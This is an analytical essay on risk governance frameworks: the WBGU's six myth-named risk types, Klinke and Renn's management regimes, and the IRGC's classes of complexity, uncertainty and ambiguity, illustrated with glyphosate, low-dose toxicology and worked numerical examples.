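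Funtowicz and Ravetz accept the objection and build it into their diagram. They write that facts and values "cannot be realistically separated" in post-normal science, and the far end of their uncertainty axis includes ethical uncertainty as well as gaps in knowledge. They treat the diagram as an aid to thinking and expect problems to move between zones as debate and research proceed. Hoppe answers that people construct policy problems rather than simply find them, so a cell records how the parties currently define the problem. He advises treating every problem as unstructured at first. This prevents the town's objections from being excluded by the initial definition of the problem, but it also means treating routine problems as open disputes until someone shows otherwise.

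A European project that brought Stirling together with Ortwin Renn from 2001 to 2003 produced a more practical answer. In *The precautionary principle*, Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004) proposed screening each threat for seriousness, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity. They admitted that these features are interrelated and that regulators can hardly check them in separate steps, so they proposed letting different aspects of one threat go through different procedures in parallel.

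The objection is strongest against sorting a whole project into one cell before the debate begins, and weaker against Renn's distinction between claims that need data and claims about what people owe each other. Parallel procedures maintain that distinction, but the government still has to combine their results into a single decision about whether to build.

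## Six risk types named after Greek myths, 1998 to 2002

Most earlier typologies sorted problems along two axes, but the WBGU's 1998 report on global environmental dangers used eight criteria. The council reasoned that a government that applied the same rules to nuclear power stations, pesticides and melting ice sheets would handle some of them badly, but that no government could design a new strategy for every risky activity. It therefore looked for a small number of types, each with its own strategy. According to Klinke and Renn, it sorted 21 global risks into these types.

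Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung (2000), sent the report to parliament in April 2000 with a reply. In it, the government praised the council for going beyond the conventional view of risk and promised to take up whichever recommendations proved suitable.

### Eight criteria and three areas

The first two criteria are the extent of the damage and its probability. The third, incertitude, is the remaining doubt about those two estimates, from statistical error to ignorance. Ubiquity is how widely the damage would spread, and persistency is how long it would last. Irreversibility means that nobody could restore the earlier state, whereas replanting can sometimes restore a forest. Delay is the time between the cause and the damage. Mobilisation is the conflict and fear that a risk provokes when people feel it violates their interests or values, or that others get the benefits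 while they bear the danger.

Klinke and Renn drew the additional criteria from research on how people perceive risks. They linked ubiquity to justice among people alive today, and persistency to justice between generations. Both criteria are convenient to measure, but how widely a risk spreads is a poor indication of how unfair it is. The nuclear waste repository would score low on ubiquity because one town would take the whole country's waste, and the town objects for that same reason.

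The scores place each risk in one of three areas. In the normal area, damage and probability are fairly low, scientists understand both, and the effects are local, temporary and reversible. The council's examples were hydroelectric plants and household waste dumps. For these risks, it accepted the usual formula of probability times damage and thought existing law was mostly sufficient. A risk usually enters the intermediate area if it scores badly on even one criterion, as large dams and hazardous waste dumps do. One criterion is fierce public conflict, so protest alone can move a risk out of the normal area, however small experts think the risk is.

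A risk falls in the intolerable area if its benefits are slight as well, or if probability times damage is extreme. The council's examples were a nuclear winter and the collapse of the ocean currents that carry heat around the globe. Governments should normally ban whatever causes such a risk, unless society agrees to accept it for its benefits. The English edition by the WBGU (2000) calls the upper two areas "transitional" and "prohibited".

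These areas deal with one complaint about expected loss, that it made the imaginary warehouse's leak and explosion look equally serious. Under the council's criteria, the leak would be a normal risk and the explosion an intermediate one because of the damage it could do. But Klinke and Renn give no number for where "high" damage begins, so two regulators could apply the same criteria to the warehouse and disagree.

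### From eight criteria to six types

If each of the eight criteria could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn explain that some criteria nearly always occur together and that other combinations have few or no real examples. The council therefore grouped risks that were extreme in the same respect. It left out harms that are almost certain to happen, because a serious one is plainly unacceptable. It also left out small accidents that together claim many victims, such as car crashes (Klinke and Renn, 2006, *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*). Car crashes, the IRGC's standard example of a simple risk, therefore have no mythological type.

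| Type | Probability | Damage | Deciding criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damocles** | Low | High | Potential for catastrophe | Nuclear power, large chemical plants, dams, meteorites |
| **Cyclops** | Uncertain | High | Uncertain probability | Floods, earthquakes, AIDS, early-warning systems for nuclear weapons |
| **Pythia** | Uncertain | Uncertain, possibly very high | Uncertainty about both | Runaway greenhouse effect, mad cow disease, some genetically modified plants |
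| **Pandora** | Uncertain | Uncertain | High persistency, with wide spread | DDT, chemicals that disrupt hormones |
| **Cassandra** | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change, slow damage to ecosystems |
| **Medusa** | Low | Low | High mobilisation | Electromagnetic fields |

Each name is a reminder of its risk type. Damocles had to dine beneath a sword that hung by a thread. A Cyclops had one eye, and experts can estimate the possible damage from a Cyclops risk but not its probability. Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and he did not realise that she meant his own. Pandora's box let out evils that nobody could put back. The Trojans ignored Cassandra's accurate warnings, and the sight of Medusa turned people to stone.

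Under the council's procedure, an official assigns a risk to a type only after checking that there are grounds to suspect a causal link, that someone has identified the possible damage, and that experts can roughly estimate its probability. Risks that fail this check go to a separate strategy for unknown risks. But experts cannot estimate the probability or damage of Pythia and Pandora risks with any confidence, so an official who applied the check strictly would never assign a risk to either type. The practical effect is probably small, because the strategy for unknown risks also relies on containment, research and early warning.

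### Ranked strategies

The council ranked three strategies for each type so that governments with limited money would know where to start. Klinke and Renn then grouped the types into three management regimes.

| Type | First priority | Second priority | Third priority | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damocles** | Reduce the possible damage | Make systems more resilient | Prepare for emergencies | Science-based |
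| **Cyclops** | Find out the probability | Guard against surprises | Prepare for emergencies | Science-based |
| **Pythia** | Take precautions | Improve knowledge | Prepare for emergencies | Precautionary |
| **Pandora** | Develop substitutes | Limit quantities and spread | Prepare for emergencies | Precautionary |
| **Cassandra** | Strengthen long-term responsibility | Keep reducing the risk | Prepare for the damage | Discursive |
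| **Medusa** | Build confidence | Improve knowledge | Communicate about the risk | Discursive |

For Damocles risks, the council put reducing the damage ahead of reducing the probability. It criticised past nuclear safety policy for concentrating on making a meltdown even less likely, when a reactor design with a less destructive worst accident would have been more useful. This preference doesn't follow from expected loss, because halving the chance of an explosion at the warehouse and halving its damage would each reduce the expected loss by €50,000 a year. But the estimated probability of 1 in 10,000 may be wrong, and storing half as much explosive material would reduce the damage from an explosion whatever the true probability is.

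For a Cyclops risk, the WBGU's first priority was research into the probability. It also recommended a United Nations Risk Assessment Panel to connect national risk centres and collect their findings. In the meantime, strict liability would make whoever creates a risk pay for the damage even if they were not at fault. The council expected this to bring in insurers, who would hire experts to study the risk and charge more for dangerous activities. If no insurer would cover an activity, the operator might abandon it, and a government that still wanted it would have to cap the operator's liability. The German federal government agreed that stricter liability could help.

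Liability is less dependable for Pythia risks, because the damage could be worldwide and nobody could say in advance how much an operator might owe. The council suggested compensation funds instead. Its main advice was to restrict where people may use the technology, so that an unforeseen disaster would stay contained. Operators would also have to keep the danger as low as reasonably achievable or use the best available controls. Containment may come too late for a Pandora chemical, which may already have spread and will not break down for generations. The council's first priority was therefore to find a substitute, followed by limits or a complete ban.

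The discursive regime covers Cassandra and Medusa risks and has little to do with discovering facts. Klinke and Renn attribute the neglect of Cassandra risks partly to short election periods, which give politicians little reason to act on distant harm. They recommend international institutions, codes of conduct for multinational companies and a larger role for the people who will eventually suffer the damage. For Medusa risks, they recommend setting up independent bodies that the public trusts and involving affected people in licensing decisions. Medusa is the only type without emergency planning, because the experts do not expect an emergency.

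Klinke and Renn say that each regime emphasizes one kind of strategy and gives the others a secondary role, and they describe Cyclops as needing both science-based and precautionary measures. The regimes also do not follow from how much experts know. In Klinke and Renn's table of incertitude, Damocles, Cassandra and Medusa all have known probabilities and damage, yet Damocles calls for science-based management, while Cassandra and Medusa call for discourse.

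### Moving a risk towards the normal area

Every strategy is meant to move a risk into the normal area, where ordinary regulation and insurance can deal with it. Neither the council nor Klinke and Renn wanted to reduce risks to zero. They expected most risks to pass through several types before reaching the normal area, as research improved the estimates and regulation changed the danger itself.

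Klinke and Renn trace an imaginary chemical used worldwide. It is highly persistent, and scientists have reason to suspect irreversible effects, so it starts as a Pandora risk. Regulators stop it from spreading everywhere, which makes it a Pythia risk, with its probability and damage still uncertain. Research then establishes that the damage could be large, and the chemical becomes a Cyclops risk. Once further research finds that the probability is low, it becomes a Damocles risk. If engineers can then reduce the possible damage to an ordinary level, it enters the normal area.

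The chemical could be classified or handled differently at several points. If the probability of damage turned out to be high and the damage would appear only after a long delay, the chemical would become a Cassandra risk. Without the delay, Klinke and Renn would expect a ban or a rapid switch to a substitute. If nobody could reduce the damage, the authorities would have to decide whether the benefits justified a small chance of disaster. If the damage was reduced but the public did not believe it, the chemical would become a Medusa risk. Klinke and Renn compare this to the German protests against rail shipments of nuclear waste in Castor containers. They judged the health risk low, even though radiation had exceeded the limits in isolated cases, and accepted that the operators had lost credibility.

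The first step in the example is doubtful because confining the chemical reduces its ubiquity, but it still stays in the environment just as long, and high persistency is Klinke and Renn's criterion for Pandora. A regulator who treated the chemical as a Pythia risk might relax the search for a substitute too early.

Research can move a risk from science-based management to precaution, although Klinke and Renn also assume that it generally does the reverse. If inspectors at a chemical plant, a typical Damocles risk, find a form of corrosion missing from the accident models, the old probability is no longer reliable. The plant then becomes a Cyclops risk because people have learned more about it.

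### Climate change under three types

Klinke and Renn's summary table lists the "greenhouse effect" under Pythia and "anthropogenic climate change" under Cassandra. In the council's fuller table, these are different consequences of the same emissions. Gradual warming is likely, harmful and slow, so it belongs under Cassandra. Self-reinforcing warming and the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet belong under Pythia because experts know neither the probability nor the size of the damage. The council placed a collapse of the ocean currents under Cyclops and also used it to illustrate the intolerable area.

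Classifying each consequence separately is reasonable, and Stirling similarly put different parts of one problem in different cells. But it causes difficulty when a government has to decide how much carbon dioxide to allow. Under Cyclops, the government should first research the probability. Under Pythia, it should take precautions before that research is complete, and under Cassandra, it should persuade countries and companies to make long-term commitments. A government can do all three at once, but the council's tables rank strategies only within a type, so they can't be used to decide whether to take money for studying the currents from the budget for cutting emissions.

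Cassandra is also odd because the WBGU drew it in the prohibited area, although the council's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000) introduces the types as a way to sort risks in the transitional area. The council explained that such risks are really unacceptable, but people do not see them that way because the damage is so far off. A ban would be the logical response, yet the first measures on the list include voluntary commitments. This may be a realistic judgement of what governments will do, but it also means that the type reflects a political failure as well as a property of the risk.

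### Whether the discursive types cover disagreement

The discursive regime is the "ambiguity management" that Klinke and Renn proposed in 1999, partly for conflicts among experts. Its two risk types, Cassandra and Medusa, are narrower, because Klinke and Renn write that neither involves scientific uncertainty. In both cases, experts have an answer that the public or its politicians have not accepted, either because the damage is remote (Cassandra) or because the danger frightens them more than it should (Medusa). Discourse is then mostly a way to close the gap between them and the experts.

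In its own table, however, the council rates the certainty of the probability estimate as "rather low" for both types. Cassandra would then be a risk with well-understood damage and a doubtful probability, which is close to the definition of Cyclops apart from the delay.

Disagreement among experts has no type of its own. If experts disagree about how likely or how large the damage is, an official can treat the risk as Cyclops or Pythia. If they agree on the measurements but dispute whether the effect counts as damage, none of the six types fits. Klinke and Renn provided for political deliberation when the classification was in dispute, and they also wanted discussion in the other regimes if the issues were contentious. But these are additions to the scheme, and an official who only looked up a type's priorities would not find them.

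The council makes public participation a first priority when experts think people's fears are exaggerated, but not when experts agree that a catastrophe is possible. It classed nuclear power as a Damocles risk, for which mobilisation is "not decisive" and the three priorities are technical and organisational, although opponents disputed more than the chance of a meltdown. If experts had judged nuclear power nearly harmless, the same opposition would have made it a Medusa risk and given the public a part in licensing.

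An official who classifies something as a Medusa risk has to assume that the experts are right. The council wanted independent institutions to tell the public that many fears were purely hypothetical, and it wanted affected people to weigh those fears against proven dangers. Those people could take part in the decision only after someone had classified their concern as exaggerated. Klinke and Renn allow for some doubt, since they recommend further research "to be on the safe side" and would drop measures to reduce the risk only if the data confirmed that it was harmless.

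That research may not settle the matter, because a Medusa risk typically affects many people very slightly. Suppose radiation gives each of a country's 80 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying of cancer each year. It would kill 80 people a year. If the country has 200,000 cancer deaths a year, chance alone would make the total vary by several hundred, and nobody would notice the extra 80 in the statistics. A failure to detect harm is good evidence that the danger to each person is small, but weaker evidence that nobody is harmed.

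The council's scheme had difficulty classifying low doses in general. In its summary of the report, the German government lists low doses of carcinogens under Cyclops, the type for risks whose probability is uncertain. It lists public worry about cancer from low doses of ionising radiation under Medusa, although ionising radiation is itself a carcinogen. So whether a low dose counts as a gap in scientific knowledge or as a public misunderstanding depends on how much the experts trust their own estimate.

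### What Klinke and Renn changed in 2002

Klinke and Renn's 2002 paper, *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, revised the scheme after other experts and risk managers had discussed it. The six types remained. The main change to the criteria was to mobilisation, which had combined fear, protest and complaints about fairness in one score. As Klinke and Renn recount in their 2006 article, they divided it into four parts:

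- inequity and injustice in how risks and benefits are distributed
- psychological stress, which researchers can measure with questionnaires
- the potential for social conflict and for pressure on regulators
- spill-over effects, such as trouble in financial markets or a loss of trust in institutions

The revised criteria were an improvement because they require an official to assess injustice even if nobody is frightened or demonstrates. If the town chosen for the waste repository were calm, well informed and politically weak, an official who looked only for protest would have given it a low score for mobilisation. In 2006 Klinke and Renn went further and listed "violation of equity" as a separate criterion, which made nine, although they still wrote of eight. However, none of the six risk types depends on inequity, so a high score on that criterion does not lead to a strategy.

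The other change was to describe risks by their complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. Klinke and Renn used "ambiguity" in its governance sense in the 2006 article, which refers back to the 2002 paper on this point. They held that most scientific disputes about risk concern what the results mean for health or the environment rather than the measurements. Ambiguity in this sense covers disagreement among experts, which the six types left out.

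Klinke and Renn gave the example of pesticide residues in food. Most analysts agree that the risk to health is extremely low, yet many people demand strict rules. Under the 1998 criteria, the residues look like a Medusa risk, and officials would first need to win the public's confidence. If the residues are instead an ambiguous risk, the demand for strict rules may be a legitimate judgement on undisputed facts, and officials would have to answer it with reasons. Klinke and Renn did not revise the risk types to reflect this change. In the same article, they still classed electromagnetic fields as a Medusa risk, although Renn soon used the effect of such radiation on nerve cells to illustrate legitimate disagreement.

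## What the IRGC meant by ambiguity, 2005 to 2017

In the IRGC's 2005 white paper, Renn kept the WBGU's eight criteria for describing risks but sorted the risks into four classes according to what people know about them. Ambiguity became a separate class, which could include disagreement among experts as well as between experts and the public. The white paper defines that class in more than one way, and the IRGC's 2017 revision widened it. Officials who rely on different passages can therefore put the same scientific dispute over the probability of a harm into different classes.

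### The four knowledge classes

Renn calls a risk simple if the possible harm is obvious, nobody disputes the values at stake and little uncertainty remains. His examples include car accidents, known food and health risks, and natural disasters that recur regularly. Because such events are frequent and their causes are plain, analysts can compare predictions with what happens.

The causes of a complex risk can be hard to trace because two chemicals may strengthen or weaken each other's effects, an illness may appear decades after exposure, and people differ in their bodies and habits. Renn's examples include large chemical plants and the pollution load a sensitive ecosystem can bear.

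Uncertainty often remains when analysts have not fully resolved the complexity. Renn lists five sources of it: differences in how vulnerable people are, modelling errors (for instance, in extrapolating from animals to humans), chance events, the limits analysts set on their models, and ignorance. Earthquakes and terrorism are uncertain risks in this sense, as are the possible health effects of pollutants when those effects are too weak to show up in the statistics.

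Renn defines ambiguity as "giving rise to several meaningful and legitimate interpretations of accepted risk assessments results". A disagreement therefore counts as ambiguity only if people accept the same results. He divides ambiguity into two kinds. In interpretative ambiguity, people read the same result differently, for example as harmful or harmless. In normative ambiguity, they disagree about what is tolerable, perhaps because their ethical views differ or because some people get the benefits while others bear the risk.

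Renn's examples of interpretative ambiguity are low doses of radiation, low concentrations of substances that damage genes, food supplements and the hormone treatment of cattle. Suppose a low dose of radiation breaks some strands of DNA in blood cells, and the cells repair nearly all of them. One toxicologist may see the breaks as an early step towards cancer, while another may see the repair as a sign that the body is coping. For normative ambiguity, he lists passive smoking, nuclear power, prenatal genetic screening and genetically modified food.

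These examples overlap with those for uncertainty. A pollutant whose effects are too weak to show up in the statistics could easily be a gene-damaging substance at a low concentration. The risk is uncertain when an official asks how many people the pollutant will kill, and ambiguous when the question is whether a measured change in cells counts as harm. The overlap is no great problem, since most risks combine several characteristics, but the official needs to know which question is under discussion.

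The word "legitimate" is harder to apply because Renn offers no test for it, though his discussion of public perceptions gives some guidance. In his view, anyone may raise a concern, and a preference for risks that people can control deserves respect even if an economist finds it inefficient. But he thinks it wrong to give an intuitive estimate of a risk the same standing as systematic measurement. On this view, residents may legitimately reject a one-in-a-million risk of death, but their guess that the true figure is one in a hundred would not make the risk ambiguous. The guidance is less useful when two qualified experts produce conflicting estimates.

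### Disputed evidence, disputed values, or both

When the white paper turns to whether people should tolerate a risk, Renn distinguishes three cases.

| What people dispute | Kind of ambiguity | Renn's example | Who should resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence only** | Interpretative | Experts who disagree about whether a risk matters | The experts who assess the risk |
| **Values only** | Normative | Smoking | Risk managers, through a discussion of values |
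| **Both** | Both | Climate change | Experts for the evidence, managers for the values |

Scientists know how the danger of smoking rises with the amount smoked, yet countries disagree about whether to tolerate the risk. Renn explains that some leave the choice to consumers because smoking is voluntary, while others try to reduce smoking or even ban it. His other example, passive smoking, involves a different question of values because the people breathing the smoke have not chosen to. Someone could consistently oppose a ban on smoking at home and support one in restaurants.

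The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a body of experts convened by the United Nations, worked out a common account of the risks of climate change and the remaining uncertainties. Governments still had to decide, partly on the basis of their values, whether to prioritise preventing the change or limiting the damage. Renn therefore splits the judgement into two steps. Experts first characterise the risk by collecting the evidence and describing the gaps in it. The risk is then evaluated by weighing the evidence against values.

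The evidence-only case does not fit Renn's definition. He defines interpretative ambiguity as concerning the meaning of results that the parties already accept. Yet here he describes it as "ambiguity on evidence" and recommends exceedance probability curves, which can display disagreement about numbers. Such a curve shows the chance that losses will exceed each of a range of amounts, and Renn illustrates it with earthquake damage to homes in Seattle.

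At the imaginary chemical warehouse, the chance of losing more than €10 million in a year is about 1%, and the chance of losing more than €100 million is 0.01%. Once the new chemical arrives and specialists put the chance of an explosion between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the curve widens into a band, and the chance of losing more than €100 million lies between 0.01% and 1%. This is a good way to present rival estimates, and as Renn points out, it pushes experts to state their assumptions. But it could not help the readers who disagreed about whether more activity in the brain's nerve cells was harmful, because someone would have to decide whether to count that activity as a loss before anyone could draw the curve.

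### One dispute in several classes

The faulty cooling plant is a useful test of the definitions because its two engineers disagree only about the probability that the fault is in the seal.

| Passage | What it covers | Class of the engineers' dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **2005, definition of ambiguity** | Different readings of accepted results | Not ambiguous |
| **2005, three cases** | "Ambiguity on evidence" | Ambiguous |
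| **2005, management of complex risks** | Major scientific dissent about causes or remedies | Complex |
| **2017, definition of ambiguity** | Different views of the risk, including its likelihood | Ambiguous |

In his advice on managing each class, Renn writes that complex problems often come with "major scientific dissent" about how a dose produces an effect or whether a protective measure works. Experts should gather and test all the relevant claims, although this may clarify the controversy without resolving it. If wide margins of doubt remain, managers should treat the risk as uncertain. The owner of the cooling plant would commission more tests on the seal and the sensor, and take precautions if the results were inconclusive.

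The inconsistency within the 2005 text matters less than the table suggests. Renn lets the assessment team lead when a risk is complex but hardly ambiguous, and he adds that differences over how to interpret an established result need not change this. For management purposes, he also describes the fourth class as one where people both interpret the information differently and disagree about values. A dispute confined to the evidence therefore goes to experts, and the engineers would get much the same procedure whether an official called their problem complex or interpretatively ambiguous.

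The 2017 revision is harder to reconcile with this. It attributes ambiguity to "divergent perspectives on the risk, including the likelihood and severity of potential adverse outcomes". The definition no longer requires people to accept the same results, and it does not separate interpretative from normative ambiguity. Its example, genetically modified crops, begins with a controversy over the scientific evidence and mentions that the public distrusted the companies' studies. By contrast, research and expert technical work can normally handle complexity.

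Under a literal reading of the 2017 wording, the engineers' dispute counts as ambiguity. So do unknown probabilities, which Ellsberg called ambiguity but Renn had tried to exclude from the class. The change matters because the IRGC recommends expert analysis for complex risks and broad public discussion for ambiguous ones, and a public discussion would do little to help the cooling plant's owner find the fault.

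A narrower reading avoids this result. The IRGC then says that people's values and interests can differ widely in such cases, so it may have meant to include disputes about likelihood only when they also involve a conflict of values. It also presented the 2017 text as a summary of the white paper's main points, which suggests it did not intend to change the definition. But an official who has only the summary would have to guess that the IRGC meant the narrower reading.

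The 2005 definition also stayed in use. Renn (2016), in *Inclusive Resilience*, still tied ambiguity to different interpretations of the same observations or to different views of what they imply for policy. *Occupational safety and health management and risk governance*, an article in the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopaedia, OSHwiki, also repeats the 2005 definition. Two organisations could therefore both follow the IRGC and classify the same expert dispute differently.

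The 2017 definition fits real controversies better, since opponents rarely accept each other's results. The 2005 definition is more useful for choosing a procedure, because it identifies the disagreements that a better estimate would not change. But hardly any controversy meets it as a whole, so an official has to apply it to one part of a dispute at a time.

### Glyphosate under each definition

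Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015, IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The two findings on aspartame in 2023 were compatible because one concerned hazard and the other risk, but both findings on glyphosate concerned hazard, so that distinction is not enough to explain why they differ.

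The two agencies used overlapping but different evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers submitted. IARC looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, but EFSA's conclusion concerned the pure substance. Other ingredients in commercial products can be more toxic than glyphosate, and in 2016 the EU banned one of them, POE-tallowamine, from glyphosate products.

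IARC and EFSA also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. IARC gave weight to tests for a trend, in which tumours become more common as the dose rises. EFSA gave more weight to comparisons between each dosed group and the undosed animals, and to whether a result recurred in other experiments.

Scientists who agree on the data can still disagree about whether it shows an effect, because they use different statistical tests. Suppose four groups of 50 mice receive evenly spaced doses of a substance (none, low, medium and high) and develop 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. If the substance had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the high-dose and undosed groups about 6% of the time, and an upward trend at least as strong across all four groups about 2% of the time. With the customary cut-off of 5%, a scientist who tests the trend would report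 an effect, and one who compares only the high-dose and undosed groups would not.

Only this last disagreement is clearly ambiguous under the 2005 definition, because both sides accept the tumour counts and dispute what they mean. In the argument over which studies to admit, the two sides do not yet have an accepted result to interpret. The cancer dispute as a whole fits Renn's description of a complex risk, with major scientific dissent about how a dose produces an effect. If research does not settle the dissent and wide margins of doubt remain, the risk becomes uncertain. Going by his three cases, the dispute would be interpretatively ambiguous but still left to the experts. Under the literal 2017 definition, the entire dispute is ambiguous because the two agencies hold divergent views on how likely the harm is.

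Later research has not resolved the agencies' disagreement. The European Chemicals Agency decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, and EFSA found no critical areas of concern in its 2023 review. In 2025, researchers at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported more tumours in rats exposed from before birth, including at 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the EU's acceptable daily intake for humans. Their study adds to the evidence on cancer, but people can dispute its methods and relevance as they did with the earlier experiments.

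The decision to allow glyphosate involves more than whether it causes cancer. In 2017, more than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative calling for a ban. Opponents also object to the loss of wild plants and insects and to farmers' dependence on weedkillers, while many farmers value a cheap way to control weeds without ploughing. In 2023, EU member states failed to reach the required majority either for or against renewal, and the European Commission renewed the approval until December 2033. The approval decision therefore belongs in Renn's third case, where both evidence and values are in dispute. Under the 2005 text, experts would assess the cancer question and the public would debate the rest. The 2017 wording does not separate the two, so a public forum could spend much of its time on technical evidence such as mouse tumour statistics.

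### Johansen and Rausand's alternative

Johansen and Rausand did not think interpretative and normative ambiguity could be kept apart. They called the categories vague and closely related, since each can give rise to the other. For example, someone who thinks society should protect the most sensitive people may be readier to call a slight bodily change harmful. They also considered the word "interpretative" superfluous, presumably because all ambiguity involves more than one interpretation.

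Johansen and Rausand's main objection was that the IRGC's definition covers only conflicting interpretations of finished results, so it cannot explain how ambiguity enters an assessment. Analysts decide which accidents to consider, where the system ends and what counts as a loss long before there are results. Johansen and Rausand therefore defined ambiguity as the existence of multiple interpretations of the basis, content or implications of information about a risk. One person can be torn between two interpretations, or several people can each hold a different one.

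They divided the possible causes into three kinds:

- **Linguistic ambiguity** arises when a statement has two or more possible meanings. "Glyphosate", for instance, may mean the pure substance or a weedkiller that contains it.
- **Contextual ambiguity** arises when assessments start from different premises, methods or bodies of knowledge. IARC and EFSA used different rules for deciding which studies to admit.
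- **Normative ambiguity** arises when values or norms conflict, including the values that guide an analyst's choices during the assessment. Two analysts may disagree about how to weigh a few deaths against many injuries.

Each kind of ambiguity calls for a different response. Analysts can reduce linguistic ambiguity by choosing their words more carefully. If it is the main problem, they should rewrite the assessment with the people who will use it, and a responsible official can then decide as usual. Contextual ambiguity may be worth keeping, because different starting points can reveal different aspects of a problem. Johansen and Rausand recommend working with experts and affected groups to compare the alternative descriptions of the risk. When the ambiguity is mainly normative, they suggest considering a deliberative process in which the risk analysis helps people discuss their preferences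 and trade-offs.

This works well for the cancer dispute over glyphosate. An official could first make both agencies specify which product they mean, then set out how each conclusion depends on the choice of studies and statistical tests. The IRGC's categories help less with those steps because they barely cover disagreements that arise before the results.

But the new categories overlap too. Johansen and Rausand treat normative ambiguity as a special variant of contextual ambiguity, and they accept that the three kinds can become entangled. Their checklists assign more than one kind of ambiguity to 25 of the 30 risk assessment tasks they cover. An official could seldom put a whole dispute in one category, so the categories are best used as prompts for finding hidden choices.

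They also leave out much of what the IRGC wanted the public to discuss. Johansen and Rausand were writing about engineering decisions that risk major accidents, and they excluded the tolerability of a risk from their definition. They argued that whether to tolerate a risk depends on all the other aims of the decision, so being unsure about it amounts to not knowing which option to choose. If everyone agrees on how many injuries a bicycle helmet law would prevent and disagrees only about whether to pass it, Renn would consider the dispute a clear case of normative ambiguity, but Johansen and Rausand's definition excludes it.

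In Renn's scheme, experts and managers can characterise and evaluate a risk together, as long as they distinguish claims about evidence from claims about values. One way to do this is to ask whether further knowledge could narrow a disagreement. A larger experiment might show whether glyphosate causes tumours in mice, but it could not show how far farming should depend on weedkillers. The two questions need different procedures, even if the same people argue about both.

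Renn and the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven later re-examined how to interpret the four classes and proposed a modified classification in *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks* (Aven and Renn, 2020).

The distinction between evidence and values is hardest to draw in Renn's example of nerve cells in the brain. More research could show whether people with more active cells later fall ill. If they did not, scientists might still disagree about whether a lasting change in the brain was harmful in itself, and their answers would depend partly on how they thought a healthy body should be. Johansen and Rausand warned that a conflict of values can be mistaken for a dispute about facts in this way. An official who treated the question as interpretative ambiguity and left it to the experts would also be leaving them a choice about values.

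## Framing the risk and assessing public concern in the IRGC process, 2005 to 2017

In the IRGC's process, the choice of what to count as an adverse effect belongs to the first stage, before anyone estimates the risk. So by the time an official asks whether extra activity in the brain's nerve cells counts as harm, someone may already have decided.

The process has four stages. In pre-assessment, the parties decide what the problem is and set rules for studying it. In appraisal, natural scientists and engineers estimate the physical harm, and social scientists study what people fear or value about the risk, which the IRGC calls concern assessment. The third stage is characterisation and evaluation, and the fourth is management. Communication continues throughout. The IRGC mainly added pre-assessment and concern assessment to older models, which concentrated on the scientific estimate and on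 management.

### Pre-assessment

Framing means deciding what to treat as a risk and what it might harm. In Renn's example of food, consumers may worry about artificial additives, manufacturers about germs that multiply because people store food badly, and environmental groups about industrial farming. He thinks the parties will accept a common frame only if they agree on the goal, such as clean drinking water, and on whether the evidence shows a threat to it. Disputes about values and evidence can therefore both begin at this stage.

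A narrow frame can cause harm by leaving risks unassessed. In the 1990s, American refiners added more of the chemical MTBE to petrol because it reduced carbon monoxide from exhausts. Laboratory studies had suggested that it would spread easily through groundwater and persist there. Yet according to IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), nobody assessed what would happen if it leaked from underground tanks around the country. It did leak, and it contaminated drinking water in several communities. Much of the relevant knowledge existed, but producers, regulators and some environmental groups had treated MTBE as an air-quality issue. The IRGC nevertheless presents the case as a failure of knowledge.

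Early warning means watching for hazards nobody has yet recognised, or known ones about to strike. The tsunami of December 2004 killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, which had no warning system, although the Pacific had had one since 1965. In September 2007, a new Indonesian system that was only partly working gave authorities 15 to 20 minutes' notice of another tsunami.

Warning systems also raise false alarms. Suppose a government checks 1,000 new chemicals, of which 10 are dangerous. If its test detects 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the test will produce about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. A more sensitive test might find the tenth dangerous chemical, but it would probably flag more harmless ones too. The IRGC warns that repeated false alarms waste money and lead people to ignore real ones.

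Screening then directs each risk to an agency and a procedure. A risk that looks minor may get a shortened assessment. Officials can also use screening to assign a knowledge class to each risk.

### Conventions that settle a dispute in advance

The last part of pre-assessment is choosing scientific conventions, including which effects to count, which tests to use and how to apply animal results to people. Toxicologists traditionally set the limit for people at one hundredth of the highest dose that does not harm animals, so the limit depends on which effects they count as harm.

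Suppose researchers plan to feed rats a new food colouring at 1, 10 or 100 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the rules for what counts as harm are set before the test begins. At 1 mg nothing happens, at 10 mg the liver grows slightly, and at 100 mg liver cells die. If the rules count a slightly enlarged liver as harm, the highest harmless dose is 1 mg per kilogram. With a hundredfold safety margin, a 70 kg adult may then consume 0.7 mg a day. If the rules treat the enlargement as a normal response, the limit is 7 mg a day. An adult who drank one can containing 2 mg of the colouring would exceed the stricter limit but could drink three cans a day under the looser one.

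Conventions for estimating risk at low doses can matter even more. Suppose 10% of rats develop tumours at 1,000 times the dose that people receive. If the analyst assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, the estimated risk to people is 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 cases in a population of 10 million. There may be no cases if the analyst instead assumes a threshold below which the substance is harmless. The rat experiment cannot show which assumption is right. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to ban the sweetener saccharin because huge doses had caused bladder tumours in rodents, but later research showed that those tests were not relevant to people.

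Renn considers such conventions unavoidable and denies that they discredit the results, but he wants managers and interested parties to know about them and understand the reasons for them. Fixing them early also prevents manufacturers and campaigners from redefining harm after seeing the data. However, a convention can make an ambiguous risk look straightforward. If the rules already classify extra nerve activity as harmless, assessors will report no adverse effect, and an official may see nothing left to discuss.

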